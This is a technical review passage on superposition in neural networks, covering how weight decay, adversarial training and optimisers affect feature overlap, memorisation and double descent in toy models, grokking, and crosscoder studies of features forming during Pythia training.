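Most of the experiments used n = 1,000 features, with frequencies p_i proportional to i^(−a) and one active feature per input on average. Liu and colleagues trained models with six widths m between 10 and 100, 17 values of a from 0 to 2, and ten values of γ from −1 to 1. Each run took 20,000 steps on fresh data with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size and applies weight decay separately. A second set of runs used 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024.

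The final vector lengths clustered near 0 and 1, so Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2. With a large positive γ, about m features were represented, mostly the common ones. They call this weak superposition. With a negative γ, nearly all n features were represented, which they call strong superposition. This happened at every value of a.

The networks came closest to having no overlap when the decay strength γ was about 0.5. Weaker decay left some overlap, while stronger decay also removed features that could have had their own dimensions.

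The count measures only length, which a negative γ sets directly, so the loss is needed to tell whether the network can recover the features.

### Why decay removes rare features first

We can add weight decay to the earlier growth calculation for plain gradient descent. If feature i has importance I_i, variance σ_i² and a dimension to itself, its length changes at the rate

d||W_i||/dt = 4I_iσ_i²(1 − ||W_i||²)||W_i|| − γ||W_i||

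The first term is feature benefit and the second is decay. They balance when

||W_i||² = 1 − γ/(4I_iσ_i²)

If γ is larger than 4I_iσ_i², decay wins at every length and the vector shrinks to zero. For features of importance 1 with active values between 0 and 1, a decay of γ = 0.01 gives:

| p | Final squared length |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.03 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0.005 | 0 |

Weight decay shrinks all vectors at the same relative rate, but the benefit of storing a feature is roughly proportional to its frequency, so the rarest features disappear first.

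Decay also makes it harder for features to share a dimension. As calculated earlier, a feature that joins a more important one in the opposite direction initially grows at a rate of 2I_iσ_i², half its usual rate. For a feature with p = 0.05 and importance 1, this initial rate is 0.064 in an empty dimension and 0.032 in an occupied one. A decay of 0.04 would let the feature grow in an empty dimension but not in an occupied one. Moderate decay can therefore prevent overlap while the network still uses all its dimensions.

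These thresholds don't apply directly to AdamW, because it partly compensates for rare features' small gradients but leaves the decay unchanged. Liu and colleagues' networks still kept mostly the common features, as the calculation predicts.

A negative γ forces overlap for a geometric reason. If all n feature vectors have length 1 in m dimensions, then by the Welch bound each feature's squared overlaps with the others must add up to at least n/m − 1 on average. With 1,000 features, this minimum is 9 when m = 100 and 99 when m = 10. Training can change which features overlap, but it can't reduce the average below this minimum while the lengths stay at 1.

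In the trained networks, common features had vectors slightly longer than 1, and their average overlap with each other was close to the smallest possible. There were about m²/2 common features, roughly the largest number of directions that can all overlap equally in m dimensions. Rare features had vectors slightly shorter than 1 and overlapped more.

### How the loss depends on width

In weak superposition, the network reconstructs the stored features almost perfectly and outputs about zero for the rest. If it stores exactly the m most common features, the loss is

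L = (4/3) Σ_{i>m} p_i

where 4/3 is the mean square of an active value, since active values lie between 0 and 2 in these experiments. For 1,000 features and a = 1, this gives 0.81 at m = 10 and 0.41 at m = 100, so a tenfold increase in width only halves the loss. If a is above 1 and there are many more features than dimensions, the loss falls as m^(−(a−1)). The trained networks' losses agreed well with this kind of estimate when Liu and colleagues used the number of features each network had actually stored.

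In strong superposition, the loss comes mainly from interference, so doubling the width should halve it, as in the wider networks of Guo and colleagues. In the runs with 10,240 features, the fitted exponents for the fall in loss with width were 1.01 for exponentially falling frequencies, 1.0 for a power law with a = 1.2 and 0.89 for linearly falling frequencies. For the same power law, the ideal exponent in weak superposition is only 0.2, so doubling the width reduces the loss by 13%.

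The exponent increased when frequencies fell more steeply. Liu and colleagues summarise their results for strong superposition as

exponent ≈ max{1, 2(a − 1)}

The second value comes from assuming that the rare, crowded features cause most of the loss. But if the total loss were simply the sum of the losses from common and rare features, whichever falls more slowly would dominate in wide networks, and the exponent would be the smaller of the two. Liu and colleagues present the rule as an observation they can't yet derive. In further runs with widths from 50 to 150, the exponent rose less at large a than the rule predicts.

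At the same width, networks with strong superposition had a lower loss than those with weak superposition. In this model, suppressing overlap with weight decay therefore led to a higher loss than enforcing it. The ten values of γ do not include zero, so the experiments don't show that enforcing overlap is better than training with no decay.

Liu and colleagues suggest that encouraging superposition could make language models more efficient, but they did not train any to test this. They also note that language models reach strong superposition without a negative γ.

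### When smaller weights lead to more overlap

Weight decay can instead favour overlap if features are correlated. Suppose two features always have the same value x. With W = [0.71, 0.71], one dimension is enough because each feature's output is 0.5x from itself plus 0.5x from the other, which adds up to x. The total squared length of the vectors is 1, compared with 2 if each feature had its own dimension, so the weight decay penalty is smaller.

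*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to many features. If the data vary along only m directions, a linear network can reconstruct any number of features with a total squared length of m, whereas suppressing interference with a ReLU requires a squared length of about 1 for each feature. Weight decay therefore favours solutions in which related features help to reconstruct each other.

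Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model on Wikipedia text, with 10,000 common words as the features. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. At m = 200, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker at m = 800 but reappeared when they added weight decay. This comparison uses two-dimensional maps of the word vectors, which show the clusters but not the size of the overlaps.

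Weight decay may also increase overlap in image classifiers. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As they increased weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variation in the network's representation fell from 29 to 6.

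Their evidence for greater interference comes from adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that make the network give a wrong answer. An attack that changes the network's answer from one class to another also raises or lowers the scores of the remaining classes. The correlation between these score changes and the overlaps of the class vectors increased from 0.14 to 0.79 over the same range of decay.

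A likely reason for the difference from the toy model is that the classifier can't drop a class without misclassifying its images. The toy model has a fixed width, and decay reduces the number of features it represents. In the classifier, decay reduces the number of dimensions that the representation effectively uses, so the class vectors have less room. The correlation is only an indirect measure of overlap because it describes how attacks behave.

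### Why overlap helps an attacker

In the toy model, we can calculate how much an attacker gains from overlap. Let ε be the size of the attack, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. If the ReLU for feature i is open, the attack can change that feature's output by at most

ε√(Σ_j(W_i·W_j)²) = ε||W_i||²/√D_i

For vectors of length 1, this is ε if the feature has its own dimension, 1.41ε if it is in an antipodal pair, and 3ε if its share of a dimension is 1/9. On ordinary inputs, few of the overlapping features are active at once, but an attacker can change all of them slightly, choosing each sign so that the effects add up.

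The squared error from such an attack grows as 1/D_i, which equals the number of features per dimension if all features have equal shares. Elhage and colleagues tested networks with attacks of up to 10% of the average input size. The networks' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the link in small linear networks that had to identify the class with the most evidence. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Accuracy under attack fell steadily as they added classes without changing the width. When they forced one class vector to stay perpendicular to the others, attacks between the remaining classes left that class's inputs unchanged.

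They also report that the attacks they found pointed almost exactly in the predicted direction, with cosine similarities from 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence, because the predicted direction is the gradient of a linear network. A gradient-based attack should find it whether or not the classes overlap.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data and trains the network to produce the correct output despite the attack. A dropped feature has a constant output that no attack can change. According to the formula above, the network can reduce the damage to a stored feature by shortening its vector or giving it a larger share of a dimension. Both changes tend to reduce the number of features the network stores.

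Elhage and colleagues briefly tried this, attacking one randomly chosen feature at a time. The attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the input, which they considered unreasonable. They suggested that stronger types of attack might work better, but did not pursue them because of the computation and complexity involved.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, made a more systematic comparison with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They varied p from 1 down to 0.1 and gave clean and attacked inputs equal weight in the loss. Each attack was 10% of the size of the input. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In the example they show, the average overlap was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

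The amount of overlap only partly explained how robust a network was. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension, and vulnerability dipped near the sparsity at which networks arrange features in antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others. The adversarially trained networks also seem to have trained for longer than the ordinary ones, which could explain part of the difference.

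*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examined which features disappear. The networks again had 100 features and 20 dimensions, but the values of 30 features were multiplied by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. At p = 0.12 and p = 0.10, ordinary training dropped none of the features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested.

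The design makes this result almost inevitable. The attack size was 10% of the average input size. Strong features dominate the input, so this came to about 0.9 or more. The weak features never exceeded 0.2, so a single attack could be over four times as large as the signal it disturbed. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels from the range in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features than ordinary training. The experiment supports the idea that adversarial training drops weak features, but it doesn't show how general the effect is.

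To study a realistic network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active directions at a time. Reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust classifiers, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. But activations confined to fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, and overlap could then have stayed the same or even increased, as it seems to have done under weight decay in the CIFAR-10 classifiers.

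### Optimisers, schedules and added noise

Without weight decay, changing the optimiser doesn't change the loss of any arrangement, only which arrangement training reaches and how quickly. Adam should weaken the tendency of plain gradient descent to learn common features first. If a feature appears many times in every batch, its average gradient and its typical gradient size are both proportional to p, the probability that it appears in an input. Adam divides the first by the second, which removes most of the effect of frequency. With batches of 2,048 inputs, a feature with p = 0.01 appears about 20 times per batch. Much rarer features are missing from many batches, so they would still be at a disadvantage.

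Liu and colleagues used AdamW throughout, so their experiments can't test this prediction or show how AdamW compares with plain stochastic gradient descent or with Muon, an optimiser that makes updates roughly equal in size across the directions of a weight matrix. In every run, they raised the learning rate gradually at the start and then lowered it along a cosine curve, so the effect of this schedule is also unknown.

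For the larger networks, they did try batches of up to 8,192 inputs, which make the gradient less noisy, and runs of up to 80,000 steps. Neither changed the final loss. But the learning-rate experiments of Jermyn and colleagues showed that an unchanged loss doesn't rule out a change in how features share neurons.

Noise in the hidden layer should remove rare features first, as weight decay does. Suppose we add independent noise with variance s² to each hidden activation of the toy model. If the ReLU for feature i is open, the noise adds s²||W_i||² to the squared error on its output. During the linear stage, the noise therefore acts like weight decay of strength 2I_is², and a vector with a dimension to itself can grow only if σ_i² is above s²/2.

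This effect depends on the tied weights. A network with separate weights for compression and reconstruction could avoid most of the damage by making its hidden activations larger and its readout smaller. Noise can also preserve overlap. Lecomte and colleagues propose it as one of the mechanisms that strengthen chance collisions on a neuron.

Dropout sets randomly chosen hidden activations to zero during training. Zeroing one neuron completely removes a feature stored only on that neuron, but removes only a small part of a feature spread over many neurons. Dropout should therefore favour spreading each feature over several neurons. This doesn't determine how much the features overlap, because spread-out features can still have perpendicular directions.

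The effect of a penalty on activations depends on its form. For sparse features, a penalty on squared activations shrinks each vector roughly in proportion to the feature's frequency. The benefit of storing the feature is also roughly proportional to its frequency, so this penalty should not single out rare features the way weight decay does. The L1 penalty described earlier, which puts each feature on one neuron but leaves some accidental pairs, was in effect a penalty on the weights. The result therefore also applies to an L1 penalty on the weights, which is a common way to make them sparse.

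### How strong is the evidence for each procedure?

| Procedure | Effect on overlap | Setting tested | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive weight decay | Reduces it by dropping rare features | Toy model with independent features, Liu and colleagues | Strong for this model, across many widths and frequencies, but only with AdamW |
| Pull towards length 1 (negative γ) | Increases it, with nearly all features keeping long vectors | Same | Strong for overlap, but no comparison with zero decay |
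| Weight decay with correlated features | Groups related features together | Word lists from Wikipedia, Prieto and colleagues | Theoretical argument and visual comparison |
| Weight decay in a classifier | Probably increases it | CIFAR-10 vision transformers, Stevinson and colleagues | Indirect, from the pattern of attacks |
| Adversarial training | Reduces it | Toy models, Elhage and colleagues, Gorton and Lewis, Elimadi | Fairly good, though training length may have differed |
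| Adversarial training in a classifier | Possibly reduces it | ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis | Indirect, from reconstruction error |
| Higher learning rate | More neurons respond to a single feature | Networks with compressed inputs, Jermyn and colleagues | Good for neurons, but doesn't measure overlap between directions |
| L1 penalty on activations or weights | One neuron per feature, with some accidental pairs | Small model with one active feature per input | Good, since theory and neuron counts agree |
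| Larger batches or longer training | Unknown, although the final loss did not change | Toy model, Liu and colleagues | Weak |
| Noise in the hidden layer | Should reduce it if weights are tied | None | Calculation only |
| Dropout | Should spread features over neurons, with an unclear effect on overlap | None | Reasoning only |
| SGD, Adam or Muon | Unknown, but Adam should help rare features start earlier | AdamW alone, Liu and colleagues | Calculation only |

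## What forms when training examples are few?

With few training examples, a toy network uses its directions to represent whole examples instead of features. Most of the networks described so far trained on fresh inputs at every step, so they could not do this. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same toy model repeatedly on a fixed set of T inputs.

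### The fixed training set

Each input has n = 10,000 features with p = 0.001, so ten are active on average. Henighan and colleagues rescaled every input to length 1, so a network that outputs only zeros has a baseline loss of 1. They trained each network for 50,000 steps with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.01, using all T examples at every step. Most networks had m = 2 hidden dimensions so that their vectors could be plotted.

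These settings are deliberately extreme because the effect is clearest when the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another and equally long. Very sparse features make them nearly perpendicular, and rescaling the inputs makes their lengths equal.

### Why an example can act as a feature

Two random inputs share np² = 0.01 active features on average, so about 99% of pairs have none in common and are exactly perpendicular. At T = 700, half of the features never appear in the training set, and many others appear only once. A feature that appears in only one example cannot be separated, using the data, from the other features active there. They always occur together and in the same proportions, an extreme case of the correlated features that merged in the earlier experiments. In effect, the whole example is one feature, active in one training input out of T and never at the same time as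 another example.

We can build a network that stores such examples perfectly. Let X_jk be the value of feature k in example j, and suppose that no two examples share an active feature. Give example j a hidden vector h_j of length ℓ, and give each feature k in it

W_k = X_jk h_j, b_k = −(ℓ² − 1)X_jk

When the input is example i, the output for feature k of example j is

X_jk ReLU(h_i·h_j − ℓ² + 1)

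If i = j, this equals X_jk, which is correct. For any other example it is zero, also correct, provided that h_i·h_j is at most ℓ² − 1. In two dimensions, the T corners of a regular polygon meet this condition if

ℓ² = 1/(1 − cos(360°/T))

Henighan and colleagues point out that any number of examples fits into two dimensions if numerical precision is unlimited. But the vectors must lengthen in proportion to the number of examples, T. Their length is 1.2 for 5 examples, 6.8 for 30 and 158 for 700.

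Ordinary features can't share a plane this way because a strongly negative bias erases their weaker values, as it does in the hexagon. A stored example always has the same strength, so the bias doesn't erase anything.

### From examples to features

To follow the change, Henighan and colleagues extended feature dimensionality to examples. They replaced the feature vectors in the formula with the hidden vectors h_i = WX_i of the training examples:

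D(X_i) = ||h_i||² / Σ_j(ĥ_i·h_j)²

Here ĥ_i is h_i rescaled to length 1. In a regular polygon of T examples, each example gets 2/T of a dimension.

At small T, the trained networks matched this value. The feature vectors W_i looked scattered when plotted, but the hidden vectors of the examples formed a clean polygon. At large T, the network largely ignored 9,995 features, and the vectors of the other five formed a pentagon. Their dimensionalities were clearly below 2/5, probably because the many tiny vectors of the ignored features add up in the denominator. Between the two regimes, neither plot was clean, both kinds of dimensionality were low, and the loss on new inputs peaked.

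In comments that Henighan and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Jermyn reported a replication with the same three regimes but different boundaries:

| | Original | Jermyn's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon of examples | T up to about 700 | T up to about 100 |
| Neither clean | About 700 to 5,000 | About 100 to 20,000 |
| Pentagon of features | From about 5,000 | From about 20,000 |
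| Highest test loss | About 1.01 | Up to 5,000 |

Jermyn couldn't find the cause of the differences, and the original team suspected an unnoticed difference in settings. The evidence that the regimes exist is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular value of T.

The losses should also be compared with a baseline of 1, the loss of a network that outputs nothing. By symmetry, each feature accounts for 1/10,000 of that loss, so storing five features perfectly lowers it by only 0.0005. A two-dimensional network that "generalises" here is still barely better than the baseline. The original peak of 1.01 is slightly worse than the baseline, while Jermyn's networks produced enormous false outputs.

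Wider networks are a fairer test, and Henighan and colleagues varied T and m together, training four networks at each combination. In some regions more data raised the test loss, and in others more hidden dimensions did. The polygon calculation suggests that width matters because, in m dimensions, the vector length needed to store T examples perfectly grows only as T^(1/(m−1)). For 700 examples, it drops from 158 at m = 2 to between 4 and 5 at m = 4. A wider network can therefore memorise many more examples before the vectors become impractically long, so the messy regime should shift towards larger datasets.

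### The peak in between

Double descent is a pattern in which test loss falls, rises to a peak and falls again as some quantity increases. The explainer *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* identifies model size, dataset size and training time as three such quantities. In the toy model, the peak appears as T grows, with a separate network trained for each value of T. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) places the peak where a model can only just fit its training set.

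Linear regression shows how more data can hurt. When the model has as many weights as there are examples, it can fit them all exactly, but the training inputs usually vary very little in some direction. The fit then needs a huge weight along that direction to absorb small errors. ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* writes the resulting error on a test input x as

Σ_r (1/σ_r)(x·v_r)(u_r·E)

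where σ_r measures how much the training inputs vary along direction v_r, and u_r·E is the part of the best linear model's own errors that lines up with that variation. The error explodes if σ_r is small while the other two factors are not. In experiments on three real datasets and one synthetic one, removing any of the three factors weakened the peak or removed it.

Henighan and colleagues found it interesting that their peak appeared even though the targets were identical to the inputs and so had no noise. The ICLR Blogposts article argues that noise is unnecessary, because errors that even the best available model can't avoid are enough to cause a peak. The toy model always has such errors, because two dimensions can't hold 10,000 features. The original paper gives much the same explanation, that the lossy compression acts as the noise.

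The article's more substantial objection concerns overfitting, which Henighan and colleagues tentatively equated with storing examples instead of features. A linear model with more weights than examples also predicts by combining its training examples, and it often predicts well. Stored examples are useful when new inputs resemble them, but in the toy model a new input usually shares no active feature with any given stored example.

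Regularisation lowers the peak. With m = 4, where training was more reliable, reducing the weight decay made the peak higher, and raising it to 1.0 removed the peak. A decay of 1.0 is so strong that, under this learning-rate schedule, a weight that received no gradient would practically vanish over the run, whereas at 0.01 it would lose about a fifth of its size. For linear regression, *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves that with the best-chosen penalty on squared weights, more data never hurts on average, if the true relationship is linear and the inputs vary equally in all directions.

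Longer training made the peak higher. *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (Liu, 2023) found something similar for peaks across model sizes, which appeared only when the optimiser reached a sufficiently low training loss. Better optimisation could explain why Jermyn's peak was so much higher, but nobody has checked.

### What sets the switch?

Jermyn tested two explanations for when networks switch from storing examples to storing features. The first is that the switch happens when weight decay penalizes storing more examples too heavily. Stronger decay should then have moved the switch to a smaller T, but it did not. The second is that each feature must appear several times, alongside different features, before the network can distinguish it from the rest of an input. The expected number of appearances is Tp, and networks trained at very different sparsities switched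 at about the same value of Tp, roughly 10.

At T = 5,000, a feature appears five times on average, but some appear more often by chance. The five most common of the 10,000 should each appear about 14 times or more, and a pentagon needs only five features. This may be why the original networks switched a little early. The rule became less exact in networks with more hidden dimensions, and Jermyn thought that something else might also be involved.

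In *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, Marius Hobbhahn repeated the experiment with 1,000 features and p = 0.01, and the peak appeared at a dataset size ten times smaller. This result fits the rule, but it would also fit a switch that depends on T/n, because he changed n and p by the same factor. Only Jermyn's comparison across sparsities distinguishes these two explanations.

Hobbhahn also found double descent in a network with separate weights for its two layers and a ReLU between them, and in one trained with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, to pick out the largest input. The peak therefore doesn't require tied weights or squared error.

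Networks can store both examples and features if some examples repeat. In a run with T = 30,000, Jermyn included one example five times. The network stored that example at one corner of the pentagon and ordinary features at the other four. With more than five repeated examples, the network stored five of them and no features.

A rough count of benefits suggests how many repeats this takes. Storing a feature helps on Tp inputs. Storing an example that occurs R times helps on only R inputs, but on all of its np active features at once. The example wins if Rnp > Tp, or

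R > T/n

The sparsity cancels out. The observed boundary was near R = 0.4T/n for larger values of T/n, but networks needed more than T/n repeats when T/n was small. The measurements were noisy, and an example counted as memorised if its dimensionality was in the top 0.1%, which is only a proxy for memorisation.

### Looking for stored examples in an image classifier

Real networks have unknown features but known training examples, so one can look for stored examples directly. In another comment published with the paper, Chris Olah, one of Henighan and colleagues, tried this on a network with 512 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. He used the largest share that an example gets along any direction v:

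D*_i = max over v of (v·h_i)² / Σ_j(v·h_j)²

A few examples scored almost 100 times as high as typical ones, and they tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah was tempted to call them memorised but said the evidence was far from conclusive.

Hobbhahn's follow-up, *More Findings on Maximal Data Dimension*, gives good reason to doubt that a high D* score alone shows that training stored an example. The scores hardly changed during training, and even a randomly initialised network ranked the images in much the same order. Weight decay also made little difference. D* is the leverage score that Guo and colleagues used for features, applied to examples, so it is high whenever an example's activations are unusual. An odd digit can produce unusual activations even in an untrained network.

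### Does a single run make the same move?

Grokking happens during a single training run on a fixed dataset, whereas the regimes above were identified by comparing finished networks trained on different amounts of data. The network fits its training examples early but performs badly on new ones for a long time, then abruptly improves. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) summarises research on networks that learn modular arithmetic, such as addition on a clock face, which found that circuits built from waves of different frequencies replace lookup tables of memorised answers.

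The resemblance to the toy model is obvious. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) also gives an explanation that involves dataset size. Memorising becomes more complex with every added example, whereas a general rule stays equally complex however many examples it covers. With enough data, a preference for simple solutions should then favour the rule.

But this explanation needs two solutions that fit the training set equally well, which the two-dimensional toy model lacks at small T. In modular arithmetic, the rule fits as well as the lookup table, so weight decay can determine which one the network uses without raising the training loss. In the toy model, the polygon of examples can bring the training loss close to 0, while a pentagon of features leaves it close to 1, so a network that switched from the polygon to the pentagon would lose almost its entire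 fit. Grokking would be more plausible in a version with enough dimensions to reconstruct all the features well.

Some of the training histories Jermyn reported even go in the opposite direction. At T = 10,000, some networks briefly learned features but had forgotten them by the end of the run. Near the boundary for repeated examples, some networks stored an example and later dropped it. None of these experiments followed a network from a finished polygon of examples to stored features.

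The closest test in a network that does grok comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and let q_i be the share of the total activation that goes to its i-th direction. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σ_i q_i log q_i)

which equals k if k directions have equal shares. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. In a network learning modular arithmetic, it dropped sharply at the moment of generalisation.

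One would expect this if a few general features replaced many stored examples, but F does not show whether the lost directions belonged to single examples. The same paper reports that compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks had no more effective features than neurons, and suggests that their inputs are not sparse enough for superposition. Grokking may therefore reduce the number of features without the kind of overlap studied in the toy model.

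Other accounts of grokking make stored examples less central. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) proposes that a network first fits its training set using its nearly unchanged initial random features, and adapts those features only later. On this view, a network can memorise examples without giving each one its own direction. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, produced grokking in linear networks on a linear task. There, the late jump in accuracy can occur simply because an answer counts as correct only once its error falls below a threshold.

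Dataset size and training time interact. In the theory of *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), the number of examples determines whether generalising features remain stable once training has found them. But more data does not always speed up generalisation. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to fill in the table of scores that a standard algorithm uses to align two sequences. The networks reached high accuracy on new sequences in the fewest steps at an intermediate dataset size. With larger datasets, they still generalised but took more steps.

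Memorising does not always come first. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that stopping training early reduces how much image generators copy from their training data, which implies that much of the copying develops late.

### When the data rarely repeat

The polygon of examples depends on training repeatedly on the same inputs. Henighan and colleagues trained their networks on each one 50,000 times. If every input is new, storing one helps only if a similar input appears later, and each step lowers the expected loss on new inputs to the extent that its batch is representative. A model trained mostly on unrepeated data should therefore behave more like the toy model at large T.

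Some of the data will still be repeated, since text collected from the web contains many copies of the same licences, quotations and advertisements. Jermyn's experiment suggests that such passages can take directions away from ordinary features. Learning these passages isn't necessarily overfitting, because a passage that appears on thousands of pages will probably appear in new text too, which makes it a feature of the data in its own right.

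Rare features are a separate problem that avoiding repetition doesn't solve. If the rule of about ten appearances carried over, a network would need about ten billion inputs to separate a feature present in one input in a billion from whatever happened to appear with it. But the rule comes from tiny networks that made many passes over their data, and a network that sees each input only once might need more appearances.

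## What has been seen in language models during training?

Researchers have to infer which directions represent features in a language model from its activations on text, whereas in a toy model they already know the features and can read their overlaps off the weights. Any mistake in that inference carries over into their measurements of overlap.

Most of the evidence comes from the Pythia models, which have 154 public checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from each training run. A run lasts 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each, and the learning rate rises for the first 1,430 steps. Eleven checkpoints fall within the first 512 steps, which makes Pythia unusually useful for studying the start of training.

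### Two instruments for finding features

For each token, a sparse autoencoder computes a strength f_i for each of its directions d_i, most of them zero, and approximates the model's activations as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, plus a constant. This has the same form as h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, so researchers treat each direction as a feature. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues explain in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that an autoencoder must be very large to recover all the concepts in a language model. Their autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million directions.

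Researchers can follow training by fitting a new autoencoder to each checkpoint, as *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) did at six points in the training of a Japanese–English model. But two such autoencoders can differ greatly even when the model has not changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and the two shared just 30% of their features. This method can also hide a change in the model. The bilingual study set the number of active directions to 32 at every checkpoint, so it could not show whether the model came to use more features at once.

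A crosscoder learns one set of features for all checkpoints. It takes the activations that the same token produces at every checkpoint and computes from them a single strength f_i for each feature i. Each feature has a separate direction d_i(c) at each checkpoint c, and a penalty shrinks this direction to almost nothing where the feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations. The length of d_i(c) therefore shows when a feature appears and fades, without any need to match features between checkpoints. However, the penalty suppresses weak features, so it can make a gradual start look sudden. And if a feature slowly changes which tokens activate it, the crosscoder may split it into two, one that fades and one that appears.

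The choice of checkpoints also affects the results. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a crosscoder to the output layer of Pythia-1B and found that 24% of its features peaked early and then decayed. Leaving out the checkpoints before step 256 reduced that share to 0.02%.

### New features near step 1,000

For *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints from each. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 features, while the model's layers are 768 dimensions wide.

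Most features fell into two groups. Initialisation features existed before training. They dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Emergent features mostly began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and reached full strength at widely different times.

Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M exist from initialisation. A likely reason is that the network starts with a random vector for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. In 768 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by 0.036, and the largest of 50,000 such overlaps is only about 0.15, so a readout with a threshold can identify which token is present. Token identities are therefore in superposition before the first training step, even under the strict definition that requires a readout to recover them.

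Emergent features tend to last. Most were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would be present at 66%, because 21 of the checkpoints are at step 1,000 or later. The features' directions changed drastically around step 1,000. The directions before and after were nearly perpendicular, as two unrelated directions would be in so many dimensions. After that, they rotated more slowly.

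Simple features generally appeared before complex ones. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help the model continue a sequence it has already seen appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features, and those that peaked later tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.31, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores.

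Before step 1,000, the loss falls quickly, but few new features form. The model is mainly learning how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which, and its loss approaches the lowest value these statistics allow. Ge and colleagues therefore divide training into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase.

They also checked whether the length of a feature's direction is a good measure of its strength. At each checkpoint, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the activations whether the feature was active. The classifier made fewer errors where the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. But the labels came from the crosscoder itself, so this test can't show that the model uses the feature. Better evidence of use is that removing a few dozen features was enough to disrupt the model's performance on tasks such as subject–verb agreement.

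### Did the overlap itself change?

Ge and colleagues also computed the feature dimensionality, D_i, of each crosscoder direction and summed the values at each checkpoint. The total fell at first, then rose around step 1,000, and in Pythia-160M it ended at about 70% of the layer's width. The total followed the same pattern in Pythia-6.9B but was lower, probably because that model's crosscoder had 8 features per dimension instead of 128. This is the most direct evidence on overlap during training, because other checkpoint studies measured when features appear or how many dimensions the activations occupy.

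The total depends on how evenly the directions fill the space and is a poor measure of how many features share each dimension. For 98,304 random directions of equal length in 768 dimensions, the total would be about 762, or 99% of the width, although each feature would have less than a hundredth of a dimension. A total of 70% means that the trained directions are more concentrated in some parts of the space than random ones would be.

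Ge and colleagues suggest that the initialisation features first form weak superposition and are then compressed to make room for the emergent features. A simpler possibility is that the activations themselves collapse into fewer dimensions, which would crowd the crosscoder's directions together because they have to reconstruct those activations. Other studies show that the activations do collapse early in training. The dip is therefore good evidence that the geometry changes, but weaker evidence that the model is packing more features into each dimension.

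### Do other methods give the same dates?

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on successive checkpoints, mainly of Pythia-410M. Each autoencoder started from the weights of the previous one, so that a feature could be followed across checkpoints. This avoids most of the spurious differences caused by random seeds, but it might also make features look more persistent than they are. The researchers compared other ways of training the autoencoders and concluded that the overall pattern was real.

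One study found that features for single tokens were present from the start of training, while features for broader concepts formed later. For each feature, it took the 25 tokens in context that activated the feature most strongly at the end of training. It then measured how similar the model's activations on these tokens were at earlier checkpoints, compared with activations on random tokens. For most features, the similarity rose gradually. Since the method selects features and examples from the final checkpoint, it can't detect a feature that formed and later vanished. Feature directions kept drifting after the features had become recognisable, and settled only late in training.

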